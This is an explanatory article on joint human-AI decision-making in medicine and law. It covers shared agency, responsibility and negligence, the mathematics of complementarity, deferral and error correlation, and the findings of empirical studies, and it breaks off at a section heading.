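# Joint decisions by humans and AI, and whether declining to consult AI can be negligent or unlawful

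## What does it mean for a person and an AI to make a decision jointly?

A person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system make a decision jointly when both contribute to it. Doctors consult such systems when reading scans, lawyers when searching for precedents, judges when assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and auditors when looking for irregular entries in a company's books. Computer scientists and psychologists study when the pair does better than either alone, and why it often does not. Philosophers ask whether the machine takes part in the decision at all. The more pressing worry for lawyers is that once an AI system is good enough, professionals who do not consult it might fall short of the care they owe clients and patients, even though some laws require a human to make the decision.

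### One scan, two readings

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a case in which a radiologist reads a patient's CT scan as normal, while an AI system flags an abnormality in the same images. This case is enough to introduce most of the field's vocabulary.

The flag is *AI advice*, meaning an output of an AI system (a classification, score, flag or recommendation) that reaches a person who makes or shares in the decision. If the radiologist replaces the AI's answer with her own, she *overrides* the system. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong flag when her own judgment or a check would have caught the error. *Under-reliance* is rejecting a correct flag. The radiologist and the system achieve *complementarity* when, over many scans, they do better together than either would alone.

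A *joint decision* is a decision whose outcome depends on both a person's judgment and an AI's output, under a fixed rule for combining them. A radiologist who signs whatever the software produces has not made a joint decision, because her own judgment has no effect on the report, and neither has a radiologist who never opens the software. Computer scientists call the fixed rule a protocol. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) defines a protocol as specifying the order in which the answers come in, how they combine, and how any intermediate results turn into the final one. A department where each radiologist looks at the AI's reading when she feels like it has no protocol in this sense, so there is no single way of combining the two whose quality could be assessed later.

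### Five arrangements

The same scan can pass through a hospital under at least five arrangements, and the answer to "who decides?" changes with each.

Under *advice*, the AI's reading goes to the radiologist and she decides. The person deciding can also reach an answer that neither side started with. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr Parker, prefers close monitoring and no drugs. The disagreement might prompt her to settle on a short course of treatment. The order of events matters too. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, worry that a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first could reverse-engineer her own to fit it. One remedy they mention is software that only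 reacts to a diagnosis the physician has already made.

*Pooling* takes that precaution further. The radiologist and the AI each read the scan without seeing the other's result, and a rule combines the two readings. Suppose the radiologist puts the probability of cancer at 30%, the AI's score is 80%, and the hospital recalls patients for further tests above 50%. With equal weights, the combined figure is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 55%, so the hospital recalls the patient. With a weight of 0.7 on the radiologist, it is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 80 = 45%, so the hospital does not. The readings are the same either way, so whoever set the weights decided this case, probably months earlier and without this patient in mind. Other pooling rules avoid arithmetic by accepting two matching readings and sending conflicting ones to another reader.

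Under *deferral*, each scan goes either to the AI or to the radiologist. A hospital might let the software sign off every scan with a very low risk score and send her the rest. It might also train the system that sorts the scans. Ferrario describes work in which researchers trained a classifier together with a system that routes each case to the classifier or to one of several human experts. Either the AI or the radiologist decides each scan, so the individual decision is not strictly joint. The department's output as a whole is joint, because the software affects which scans she sees and she decides those.

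The radiologist can also go first. Under *checking*, she signs her report and the system compares it with its own reading. If the two conflict, an alert appears before the report goes out. She still decides, but the software determines which of her decisions get a second look, and if it misses an error, that error goes out under her signature. She can also dismiss a correct alert. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 rollercoaster accident at the Alton Towers amusement park, where five people were seriously injured because a human had overridden a computerised safety system.

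The last arrangement is *veto*, where the AI's report stands unless the radiologist cancels it. On paper she has the same power as under advice, to accept or refuse the AI's answer, but the two differ in what happens when she does nothing. If two hundred reports an hour go out by default, the system in effect decides nearly all of them, because she can veto only what she has time to check. Lawyers discuss this under the heading of *human oversight*, a person's power and practical ability to understand, check and override an AI system. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Pozzi and colleagues complain that provisions of this kind leave open when a person ought to do so.

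### What it takes to act together

In all five arrangements, the outcome depends in some way on both a person and a machine, but that does not settle whether the two act together. Philosophers developed their main accounts of acting together with human beings in mind. They often start from an example of John Searle's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses. In one case, people scattered about a park run to the same shelter because it starts to rain. In the other, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a piece set in the park. Only the dancers are doing something together, and a theory of joint action has to explain what distinguishes them from the people running from the rain.

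Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, explains shared intention through each person's own intentions. You and I share an intention to paint the house when each of us intends that we paint it, each intends that we do so because of both our intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between us. If I plan to paint it green all over and you plan to paint it purple, we do not share the intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not enough for our plans to fit by luck, because each of us must be disposed to restore the fit if it breaks down. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a discussion of Bratman's 2014 book, adds that the parties must be mutually responsive, adjusting to one another's intentions and actions as they pursue their common end.

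Margaret Gilbert thinks that personal intentions do not amount to a shared intention, however well they mesh. According to Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, people share an intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend something as a body. For example, Gina and Harry make such a commitment when she asks whether they should go to the library this afternoon and he says "Sure". People can also jointly commit to decide something as a body, as *Mind the Economy/Justice 161*, an Il Sole 24 Ore newspaper column on her work, notes. According to Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, two consequences of joint commitment are among the marks of acting together. The parties have obligations to one another, and none of them may leave early without the others' agreement. Some philosophers find the second requirement too strict because it forbids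 unilateral withdrawal.

The radiologist's software fails Bratman's test under all five arrangements. A typical scan reader turns an image into a score. Nothing in it represents the radiologist or a diagnosis that the two are making together, so it does not intend that they make one. If the objective that engineers trained it on counted as an intention, the arrangements would differ in how much mutual responsiveness they allow. Pooling and deferral rule it out by design, because pooling keeps each reading from influencing the other, and under deferral the two never read the same scan. They resemble the picnickers, except that someone at the hospital planned the convergence. Under veto, the radiologist responds to the software, but it does not respond to her. Checking does a little better, because the alert depends on what she wrote and her next step depends on the alert. Advice over several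 rounds comes closest, because she can question the system and it can revise its answer.

*Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, a 2008 draft by Bratman, also limits his account to small-scale cases without asymmetric authority, such as two people singing a duet, and so excludes an orchestra with a conductor. Advice, checking and veto all give the radiologist the last word, so they would fall outside the account even if a junior doctor took the software's place. People in hospitals often act together under somebody's authority, so a poor fit with the account does not prove that the radiologist has no partner.

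Gilbert's conditions rule the software out more plainly. The radiologist has no obligations to it and does it no wrong if she closes the window halfway through a case. If she needs anyone's concurrence to do that, it is the clinical director's, because the hospital has made the protocol compulsory. The radiologist, her colleagues and the managers who bought the system are jointly committed to using the software, but the software is not a party to that commitment.

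### A party to the decision, or a tool?

The argument against treating an AI as a party to a decision builds on Gilbert's account by adding responsibility. Deciding something with another person means committing oneself to them and being ready to answer for the outcome. Only something that can weigh reasons and be held to account can do that. A diagnostic system can't, because nobody can persuade it that it was careless, strike it off a professional register or make it pay damages. On this view, the radiologist makes the decision and the AI is an instrument, however accurate it is.

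In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) imagine a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel hold that the physician may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. The example does show that responsibility falls wholly on the physician, but it is less clear that she has to set the diagnosis aside. If the colleague was right far more often than she was, many patients would want her to adopt it and answer for that choice herself.

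List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues against the assumption that only human beings can be responsible for what they do. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the harm. Theorists of group agency respond that the company itself was an agent and should have borne some of the responsibility. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Firms and courts meet that definition without having brains of their own, and he describes them as AI systems that run on social hardware. If a company can be responsible for what it does, then running on electronic hardware does not in principle prevent an AI system from being responsible too.

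List does not claim that existing AI systems are fit to bear responsibility. To be so, an entity must be able to make moral judgments about its choices and respond to them, have access to the information those judgments need, and control which option it takes. List writes that early AI systems do not come close, and that some weaker ones may be best viewed as "advanced tools". His argument for group agents also suggests that the scan reader is not an agent. He says we have provisional reason to credit a collective with agency when we cannot make sense of its behaviour without doing so, and we can explain an image classifier's scores without attributing beliefs and wishes to it. A system that ordered further scans, chased missing results and rebooked patients on its own would be a harder case.

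List's remarks on people suggest that the radiologist and the software do not form a group agent the way a company's staff do. Workers on strike act jointly, for example, but the agents are still the individual workers. A group agent that can bear responsibility needs its own procedures for judging right and wrong, such as a firm's ethics committee or compliance department, which the hospital has but the radiologist and the software lack. Philosophers have not settled the question. The programme of a July 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), lists a talk by David Storrs-Fox called "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?"

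List also concludes from his account that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only where the system or its legal representative is fit to be held responsible for what the system does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous given the technical difficulties, and that transferring liability fills a responsibility gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group that takes it on responsible.

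Another way to bring AI closer to the status of a party relies on how doctors treat each other's views rather than on agency. In Germany another expert automatically reads each breast-screening image, and patients and physicians often ask for second opinions. Kempt and Nagel examine the proposal that an AI could give these opinions, and accept about half of it. Among doctors, they argue, a second opinion comes from an equal. If it conflicts with the first, the two are in a peer disagreement, so each has reason to lose some confidence, and they settle the matter by exchanging reasons. A physician who disagrees with a machine can't ignore its output, but she can't argue with it either, because it responds only to data. Techniques that show which features most influenced an output do not help enough, in their view, because the physician has to supply the reasons herself.

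Their solution is the *rule of disagreement*. A physician's diagnosis stands if the AI confirms it, but if the AI contradicts it, she must get a second opinion from another physician. In effect, the rule pools the two judgments and has a human break any tie, and people remain responsible throughout.

One objection to the rule is that doctors prescribe medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, so a certified system with a better record than the average physician ought to count as an equal. Kempt and Nagel answer that a physician can use the record to decide which side to back, but this does not resolve the disagreement, and somebody must still answer for the diagnosis of this patient. Pozzi and colleagues add that a lung clot needs prompt treatment, that finding another physician takes time, and that the second physician may recommend yet another treatment. Jongsma and Sand argue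 in *Agree to disagree* that a physician owes reasons when she agrees with the machine as well as when she disagrees. That seems right, and it exposes the rule's weakness: it calls for a colleague only when the two disagree, so it misses cases where the radiologist and the software make the same mistake.

Kempt and Nagel had in mind systems that take in data and put out a diagnosis, but a physician can now type her objection to a language model and get back a revised answer with an argument for it. Whether that argument reflects what produced the answer is unsettled, and the model still bears no consequences if the patient dies. The view that AI is only a tool therefore depends more on the claim that AI can't be held answerable, and less on the claim that it can't respond to reasons, than it did in 2021.

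### What complementarity is evidence of

A patient may not care whether the software was a party to his diagnosis, but he wants to know whether to believe the diagnosis. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) address people in his position. They assess the whole process, in which a person and an AI system work under a fixed protocol on one kind of task.

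Take a set of past cases for which the truth has since come out, and let $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_{HAI}$ be the average error of the person, the AI and the pair on those cases. The pair achieves complementarity when

$$L_{HAI} < \min\{L_H, L_{AI}\}.$$

Whether a person and an AI achieve complementarity, meaning that they make fewer errors together than either would alone, depends on the errors each makes. Ferrario and colleagues examine what complementarity means, and they think researchers have expected too much of it. The formula only compares error rates. If the radiologist errs on 40% of scans, the AI on 38% and the pair on 35%, they have achieved complementarity, even though their error rate is still unsafe for patients. The formula also requires the true answers, so it can't help the radiologist with the scan she is reading. An average can hide a group of patients for whom the pair does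 worse, and a tiny improvement that takes an hour's deliberation counts the same as a large one that takes no extra time.

Ferrario and colleagues propose treating complementarity as "evidential rather than constitutive". Their proposal draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. A record of complementarity is strong evidence that the process is reliable, and a patient, manager or regulator has reason to accept the output of a reliable process. The record is not necessary, because if the AI never errs, no pair can beat it, yet a radiologist who always goes along with it takes part in a perfectly reliable process. The record is not sufficient either, so they also want to know whether the validation matches the conditions of use, whether staff have learned how the system fails, and whether anyone monitors it after an update.

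On this account, people can have good reason to trust a joint decision even while philosophers disagree about who made it. The account does not cover compensation when the decision turns out badly, so a patient seeking it would need a lawyer.

### Negligence, and who can be liable

An AI system has no legal personality in English law. It cannot own property, make a contract or be a defendant, so only people, companies and other bodies that the law counts as persons, such as hospital trusts, can be liable for what happens. List recounts that in 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission explore a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots.

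A patient who sues over the missed abnormality will usually sue in negligence, the branch of law that compensates people for harm caused by another's carelessness. He has to prove four things. The first is that the defendant owed him a *duty of care*, an obligation to take care towards him. Doctors clearly owe this duty to their patients, and solicitors to their clients. The second is a *breach* of that duty, which is conduct below the *standard of care*, the level of care and skill that the law expects of a reasonably competent member of the profession. The test is objective, so a radiologist who did her best can still be in breach. A mistake alone doesn't prove breach, because competent radiologists miss things too. Most of the argument about AI concerns breach, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, said in its Legal Statement of July 2026 that professionals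 can be negligent for failing to use AI.

The patient must also prove *causation*, meaning that the breach brought about the loss. He must show that with proper care he would more likely than not have escaped the harm. If the tumour was already untreatable on the day of the scan, his claim for its spread fails, however careless the reading was. Finally, he must have suffered a *loss*, such as an injury or a financial cost. A radiologist who carelessly overlooks a harmless cyst has fallen below the standard of care but owes no damages, because the mistake caused no loss.

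The software cannot be a defendant, so whose conduct the patient's lawyer examines depends on the arrangement in use. In List's account, the people who may answer for an AI system are those who operate it, those who authorise its use and those who design it. Under advice and checking, the radiologist made the final call, so the lawyer examines her conduct first, though her employer will usually pay any damages. Under pooling and deferral, the lawyer looks at whoever at the hospital chose the weights or the threshold. Under veto, much depends on whether the hospital gave the radiologist a real chance to step in.

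In a footnote, List reports a referee's suggestion of a shorter route to liability. The test for negligence is objective, the referee argued, so an owner might be vicariously liable for a system that behaved unreasonably in the owner's service, much as an employer is for an employee, even if the system had no moral agency. English law has not taken this route. An employer is vicariously liable for a wrong that a person committed, and in law software cannot commit one, so the patient has to find a human being or an organisation whose own conduct was negligent.

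## When can a person and an AI together be more accurate than either alone?

The radiologist and the AI from the first section achieve complementarity when their average loss together, $L_{HAI}$, is lower than both the radiologist's alone, $L_H$, and the AI's alone, $L_{AI}$. A loss is a score for how bad an answer is. If wrong answers score 1 and right answers score 0, the average loss is the error rate, or one minus accuracy.

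Many studies test only whether people do better with AI than without it. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a person can pass that test by always following a more accurate AI, which leaves it unclear why the person is involved, unless ethics or law requires one. Complementarity is a harder test because the pair must also be more accurate than the AI alone. When the AI advises and the person decides, the pair can pass only if the person overrides the AI in some cases where it is wrong.

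### The override condition

Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $p$ the chance that the radiologist corrects a wrong AI answer, and $q$ the chance that she spoils a right one. The AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and she leaves a share $1-q$ of those alone, which gives $a(1-q)$ right answers. The AI is wrong in the remaining $1-a$, and she rescues a share $p$ of them, which gives another $(1-a)p$. The team's accuracy is therefore

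$$T = a(1-q) + (1-a)p.$$

Subtracting the AI's own accuracy leaves $T - a = (1-a)p - aq$. This is positive only if

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. If an AI with $a = 0.90$ reads 1,000 scans, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. If the radiologist corrects 40% of the errors ($p = 0.40$) and changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones ($q = 0.05$), she gains 40 scans and loses 45. The team's accuracy is then 0.895, below the AI's 0.90. If she changes only 3% of the right answers, she loses 27 scans and the team's accuracy is 0.913. The threshold is 9, and her ratio $p/q$ is 8 in the first case and about 13 in the second.

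The table keeps $p$ at 0.40 and changes the AI.

| AI's accuracy | $p/q$ must exceed | Highest share of right answers she can spoil | Gain if she spoils none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 17% | 12 points |
| 0.90 | 9 | 4.4% | 4 points |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.1% | 2 points |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.4% | 0.4 points |

A radiologist who corrects 40% of an AI's errors ($p = 0.40$) and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones ($q = 0.05$) improves any AI that is less than 88.9% accurate and worsens any AI above that. A software upgrade can therefore make her review harmful where it used to help, even though her skill hasn't changed. With a 99% accurate AI, she would have to spoil fewer than one right answer in 250 to improve accuracy at all, and she could add at most 0.4 percentage points. In practice $p$ and $q$ would probably change too, because the errors that remain after an upgrade may be harder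 for her to spot, or so odd that anyone would notice them.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive exact conditions of this kind for yes/no questions, using the person's first judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision in each case. If the final decision never departs from an answer on which the person and the AI agree, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if, when they disagree, the final decision is right more than half the time both when it follows the person and when it follows the AI. If the AI is more accurate than the person, it is enough that the decisions following the person are right more than half the time. This is the override condition, since corrections outnumber spoiled answers exactly when most overrides are right.

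People do sometimes abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed, so Campagner and colleagues also give a general version. Write each case as three digits for the person, the AI and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so that 101 is a case where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. Let $P_{101}$ be the share of cases with that pattern, and likewise for the others. The pair achieves complementarity if and only if both of these hold:

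$$P_{101} + P_{001} > P_{010} + P_{110},$$
$$P_{011} + P_{001} > P_{100} + P_{110}.$$

The first line gives the condition for the pair to be more accurate than the AI. The number of AI errors that the final decisions correct must exceed the number of correct AI answers that they replace with wrong ones. The second line makes the same comparison with the person's first judgment. A 110 case, in which both had the right answer and the final decision was wrong, counts against the pair in both lines. These conditions follow from counting outcomes, so they require no assumption about how anyone reasons, but a hospital also can't use them to predict whether its radiologists will meet them.

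Campagner and colleagues apply their conditions to seven clinical datasets, and their published counts give real values of $p$ and $q$. In one study, 12 radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They corrected 66% of its errors and changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. That ratio of 3.3 fell short of the 4.1 needed to improve on the AI, and the pair was right 77% of the time. In another study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with a real tool that was right 73% of the time. They corrected 42% of its errors and changed 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of 7.6 against a threshold of 2.7. The pair was right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone. If the endoscopists had changed answers at the same rates with a 90% accurate tool, the pair would have been less accurate than the tool alone.

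The formula counts every error alike, and patients don't. Suppose the 40 errors that the radiologist corrects are missed cancers, and the 45 right answers she spoils turn into unnecessary recalls. Accuracy falls by half a point, yet most patients would want her to stay. Weighting each side by its average harm changes the condition to

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{\text{harm of a spoiled answer}}{\text{harm avoided by a correction}}.$$

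If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold for a 90% accurate AI drops from 9 to 0.9 when her overrides mostly add recalls, and rises to 90 when they mostly cancel recalls.

The formula also averages over cases in which the person knows something that the AI does not. In a classic example from 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a statistical formula that might reliably predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but that anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore. Similarly, a radiologist may know that a shadow is a scar from last year's operation. On scans like that one, the AI may be right only half the time, so the threshold is 1, even if the AI is right on 99% of scans overall. Under this condition, a good radiologist can therefore override a very accurate AI, as long as she does so only in the kinds of case where its accuracy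 is low.

### When both err on the same cases

The person and the AI can gain from each other only where their answers differ. Suppose each is right on 800 of 1,000 yes/no cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 40 cases (20% of 20%), exactly one is wrong on 320, and both are right on 640. Someone who settled every disagreement correctly would score 96%. If instead the person and the AI trained on similar images and tend to get the same ones wrong, both might be wrong on 160 cases. They would then disagree on only 80, and settling every disagreement correctly would give a score of only 84%.

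In practice, whoever settles the disagreements is far from always right. If that person is right 70% of the time, the independent pair scores 86.4% and the similar pair 81.6%. If that person tosses a coin, both pairs score 80%, the same as each member alone.

*Error correlation* measures this overlap. It is the correlation between two indicators, one for the person being wrong and one for the AI being wrong. It is 0 for the independent pair and 0.75 for the similar pair. A negative value means one tends to be right where the other is wrong. If two judges with 80% accuracy were never wrong on the same case, the correlation would be −0.25 and perfect arbitration would reach 100% accuracy.

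*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and boat. The researchers estimated how strongly the judgments behind the answers were correlated, given the true label. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. A person could therefore improve her accuracy more by combining her answers with those of a slightly less accurate network than with those of a second person.

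The advantage appeared only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues also define complementarity differently, as a mixed pair beating both a pair of people and a pair of machines, so their results don't directly show that a mixed pair beats its better member.

### Weighing confidence

The model that Steyvers and colleagues built also shows how a rule can settle disagreements. Each person rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and each network scored every category. Using images with known labels, the model learned how much weight to give a person's "high" or a network's 0.9, then calculated the most probable label. For example, if half of all patients have a condition, two independent judges might disagree about a scan. If one puts the chance that it is normal at 60%, and the other puts the chance that it is abnormal at 90%, the odds are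 1.5 to 1 for normal and 9 to 1 for abnormal. Combining them gives 6 to 1, or 86%, for abnormal.

On the most distorted images, a combination that used only people's and networks' answers was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the networks' scores raised this to 70.7%, and adding people's ratings and a correction for typical mistakes in each category raised it to 74.8%. People gave one rating per image while the networks scored all 16 categories, which may explain why the networks' confidence improved accuracy more than people's did.

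Correlation reduces the value of confidence too. Suppose two judges are each 80% accurate, the strength of evidence behind their answers is normally distributed, and a rule averages that evidence. The accuracy of the average is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{1+r}}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.8)\right),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two strengths once the truth is fixed and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 88.3% when $r = 0$, 84.3% when $r = 0.4$ and 80.3% when $r = 0.95$. The gain becomes very small, but it reaches zero only when $r = 1$.

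That calculation conflicts with a stronger claim that Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* They also assume yes/no questions and normally distributed evidence, and they consider every rule that uses only the two answers and the two confidence scores. They state that some such rule can beat the better member if and only if the error correlation is below a threshold $\rho^*$. For two equally accurate members near chance level, they put $\rho^*$ at roughly the members' accuracy $a$. The result does not cover a person and an AI that discuss a case and reach an answer neither had at the start.

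There are several reasons to be cautious about this theorem. For equally accurate members, the published formula for the threshold reduces to $a^2/(1-a)$, which gives 0.5 for members at chance level but 3.2 for members with 80% accuracy, and no correlation can exceed 1. Guo and colleagues say in a footnote that the formula is exact only near chance, yet they illustrate it with members of 75% and 80% accuracy. They also write that near-perfect members need an error correlation near zero, although a threshold of roughly $a$ would allow a correlation near 1. The theorem states that every rule is strictly less accurate than the better member once the correlation passes the threshold, but a rule that always follows the better member is equally accurate. Guo and colleagues leave the full derivations to an extended version.

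The data are more persuasive than the proof. Across about 4,000 pairs of a person and an image classifier, those below the threshold outperformed their better member by 4.2 points on average, and those above it did so by 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Either a sharp cut-off or a gain that fades gradually as the errors overlap more would produce that pattern.

### No rule is safe everywhere

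In the first section's pooling example, a radiologist put the probability of cancer at 30%, an AI put it at 80%, and the hospital averaged the two and recalled the patient at 55%. A party's figures are *calibrated* if, for example, the condition is present in 80% of the cases to which it gives 80%. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that calibration on both sides does not guarantee that averaging is harmless.

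Their proof builds a set of cases where a given rule fails. Here is such a set for the averaging hospital, which recalls patients whose average is above 50%.

| Scans | Truth | Radiologist | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | no cancer | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| 3 | cancer | 30% | 100% | 65% |
| 28 | cancer | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Both parties are calibrated. The radiologist gives 30% to ten scans, three of which show cancer, and the AI gives 80% to 35 scans, 28 of which show cancer. The averaging rule recalls all 38 patients and is right on 31. The AI alone is also right on 31, and the radiologist alone is right on 35. If we add a second batch of 38 scans in which the two parties swap figures, each party is right on 66 of the 76 scans and the averaging rule is right on 62, so the pair does worse than either alone. The problem in the first batch is the seven scans to which the radiologist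 gives 30% and the AI gives 80%. The AI's 80% is accurate across its 35 scans, but none of those seven shows cancer.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or no, including averaging, majority voting and following the more confident party. If a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate party on any set of cases, it must always follow the same party, except when the other reports exactly 0% or 100%. Even 95% confidence is not enough for an exception. A calibrated party that is certain is always right, so the other can safely defer to it. In the override condition, certainty makes $q$ zero, so any correction is a gain. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest letting either the person or the AI decide, with the other stepping in only to stop obvious mistakes.

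Campagner and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for rules that use only the parties' accuracies. Peng and colleagues prove the weaker claim that no such rule guarantees it, so a particular hospital's averaging rule may still work very well on its own patients. The theorem also applies only to yes/no questions scored by the share of right answers. If the hospital scored probabilities by their squared distance from the truth, averaging would never do worse than the less accurate party.

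Peng and colleagues identify two features that explain why combinations succeed elsewhere. The first is independence, which makes majority votes work, but nobody can guarantee it between a radiologist and an AI. The second is data on how both parties behave together, in the form of past cases with each party's answer and the truth.

### Learning to defer

Deferral algorithms use exactly that data. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed training a classifier that can pass a case to a human expert in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). The training set holds, for each past case $i$, the truth $y_i$ and the expert's answer $h_i$. The system produces its own answer $\hat{y}_i$ and a choice $s_i$, which is 1 if it passes the case on and 0 if it keeps it. Training minimises

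$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,\hat{y}_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i,h_i)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Engineers can add a charge for the expert's time. The system pays for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on, so it learns where she is the better bet. It can also afford to be poor at cases that it will never decide.

Suppose a hospital has 800 routine scans, on which the AI is 98% accurate and the radiologist 90%, and 200 scans of patients with earlier surgery, on which the AI is 60% accurate and the radiologist 85%. The AI alone scores 90.4% and the radiologist alone 89%. A system that sends her the 200 unusual scans and leaves the rest to the AI scores 95.4%, without either party improving. Ferrario reports a result by Donahue and colleagues on when such gains are impossible. If the combined error rate on each type of case lies between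 the two parties' own rates, the combination cannot be more accurate than either party alone when one party is at least as good on every type, or when each party's error rate is the same across all types.

The formula makes training such a system look easier than it is. Counting errors gives a function that jumps between 0 and 1, but the usual training methods need a smooth one. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treated "defer" as one more label that the classifier could choose and found a smooth substitute which, with enough data, leads to the best deferral system. In 2023, Mozannar and other colleagues proved that finding the best pair of classifier and router is in general NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that finds it quickly for every problem, so engineers use approximations.

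A deferral system, which picks either the person's answer or the AI's in each case, can beat both on average but can never beat the better of the two answers in a given case. Ferrario proposes a stricter benchmark that takes the better answer in each case and then averages over cases. By that standard, even a radiologist who followed the AI whenever it was right and never when it was wrong would not achieve complementarity. Under most standard losses, neither would any rule for yes/no questions that keeps the combined probability between the two original ones. If the radiologist estimates a 30% chance of cancer and the AI estimates 80%, then 80% is the better estimate when the patient has cancer and 30% is better when he does not, so no figure in between can beat the better estimate in either case.

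With numerical estimates, however, a combined answer can be more accurate than either one in a single case. If the radiologist measures a tumour at 10 mm, the AI measures it at 20 mm and the true size is 15 mm, the average is more accurate than both. Ferrario recommends the strict benchmark for high-stakes work, where errors in single cases matter. But nobody knows at the time which of two conflicting answers is better, so the ordinary definition is more useful to a hospital choosing between the radiologist, the AI and both together.

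### When nobody knows how good the AI is

All of this assumes that there are records of how the person and the AI have each performed on the same kind of case. Often there are none, because the model or the task is new. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a decision maker without such records can still be sure of benefiting from the AI. Their example is a scientist who can easily ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments, but can check a prediction only by running the experiment.

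In the basic model, the person and the AI each receive a signal about an unknown quantity, with normally distributed errors. The person knows how reliable her own signal is and how it relates to the AI's. She doesn't know how closely the AI's signal is related to the unknown quantity, only that the covariance between them is at least some positive amount $\delta$. She wants a rule that is at least as accurate as her own best forecast for every AI she considers possible, and more accurate for at least one. Such a rule exists whenever her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. She moves her forecast a cautious step in the direction of the part of the AI's forecast that she could not have predicted from her own.

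If the errors may be positively correlated, with a covariance of up to $\gamma$, she can improve on her own forecast with certainty if and only if

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)},$$

where $\theta$ is the truth and $\phi_H$ is her signal. The fraction is the share of the variation in her signal that is noise. If half of it is noise, the shared error must be less than half of $\delta$. So the more the two err together, the better the AI must be, or the worse she must be, before she can safely listen to it. Byun and Wilder describe this as a movement towards automation. If she knew exactly how the AI's signal relates to the truth, almost any new information in it would help her, so her difficulty comes from not knowing.

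Their benchmark is the person alone, so an AI that is just better than she is could satisfy the condition without any complementarity. The condition is still useful for a professional deciding whether to consult a tool that nobody has tested on her kind of case. They extend the result to investment decisions and, when errors are uncorrelated or negatively related, to some signals that are not normally distributed.

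Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts of 43 social science experiments. They also prompted the model to argue against the consensus or to correct errors that people were likely to make. Only one attempt, which asked for contrarian reasoning about the experiments, produced a negative correlation. Combining those forecasts with the human ones reduced the average squared error from 0.00524 to 0.00490, even though the contrarian forecasts were less accurate than the model's ordinary ones.

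## What have trials found when professionals decide with AI?

A person and an AI can be more accurate together than either alone, but in most experiments they were not. Much of the evidence comes from studies in which volunteers or professionals answered prepared questions with and without AI advice. Fewer trials took place in screening programmes, clinics and one American court, where researchers could also see what happened to people afterwards.

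### The average over hundreds of experiments

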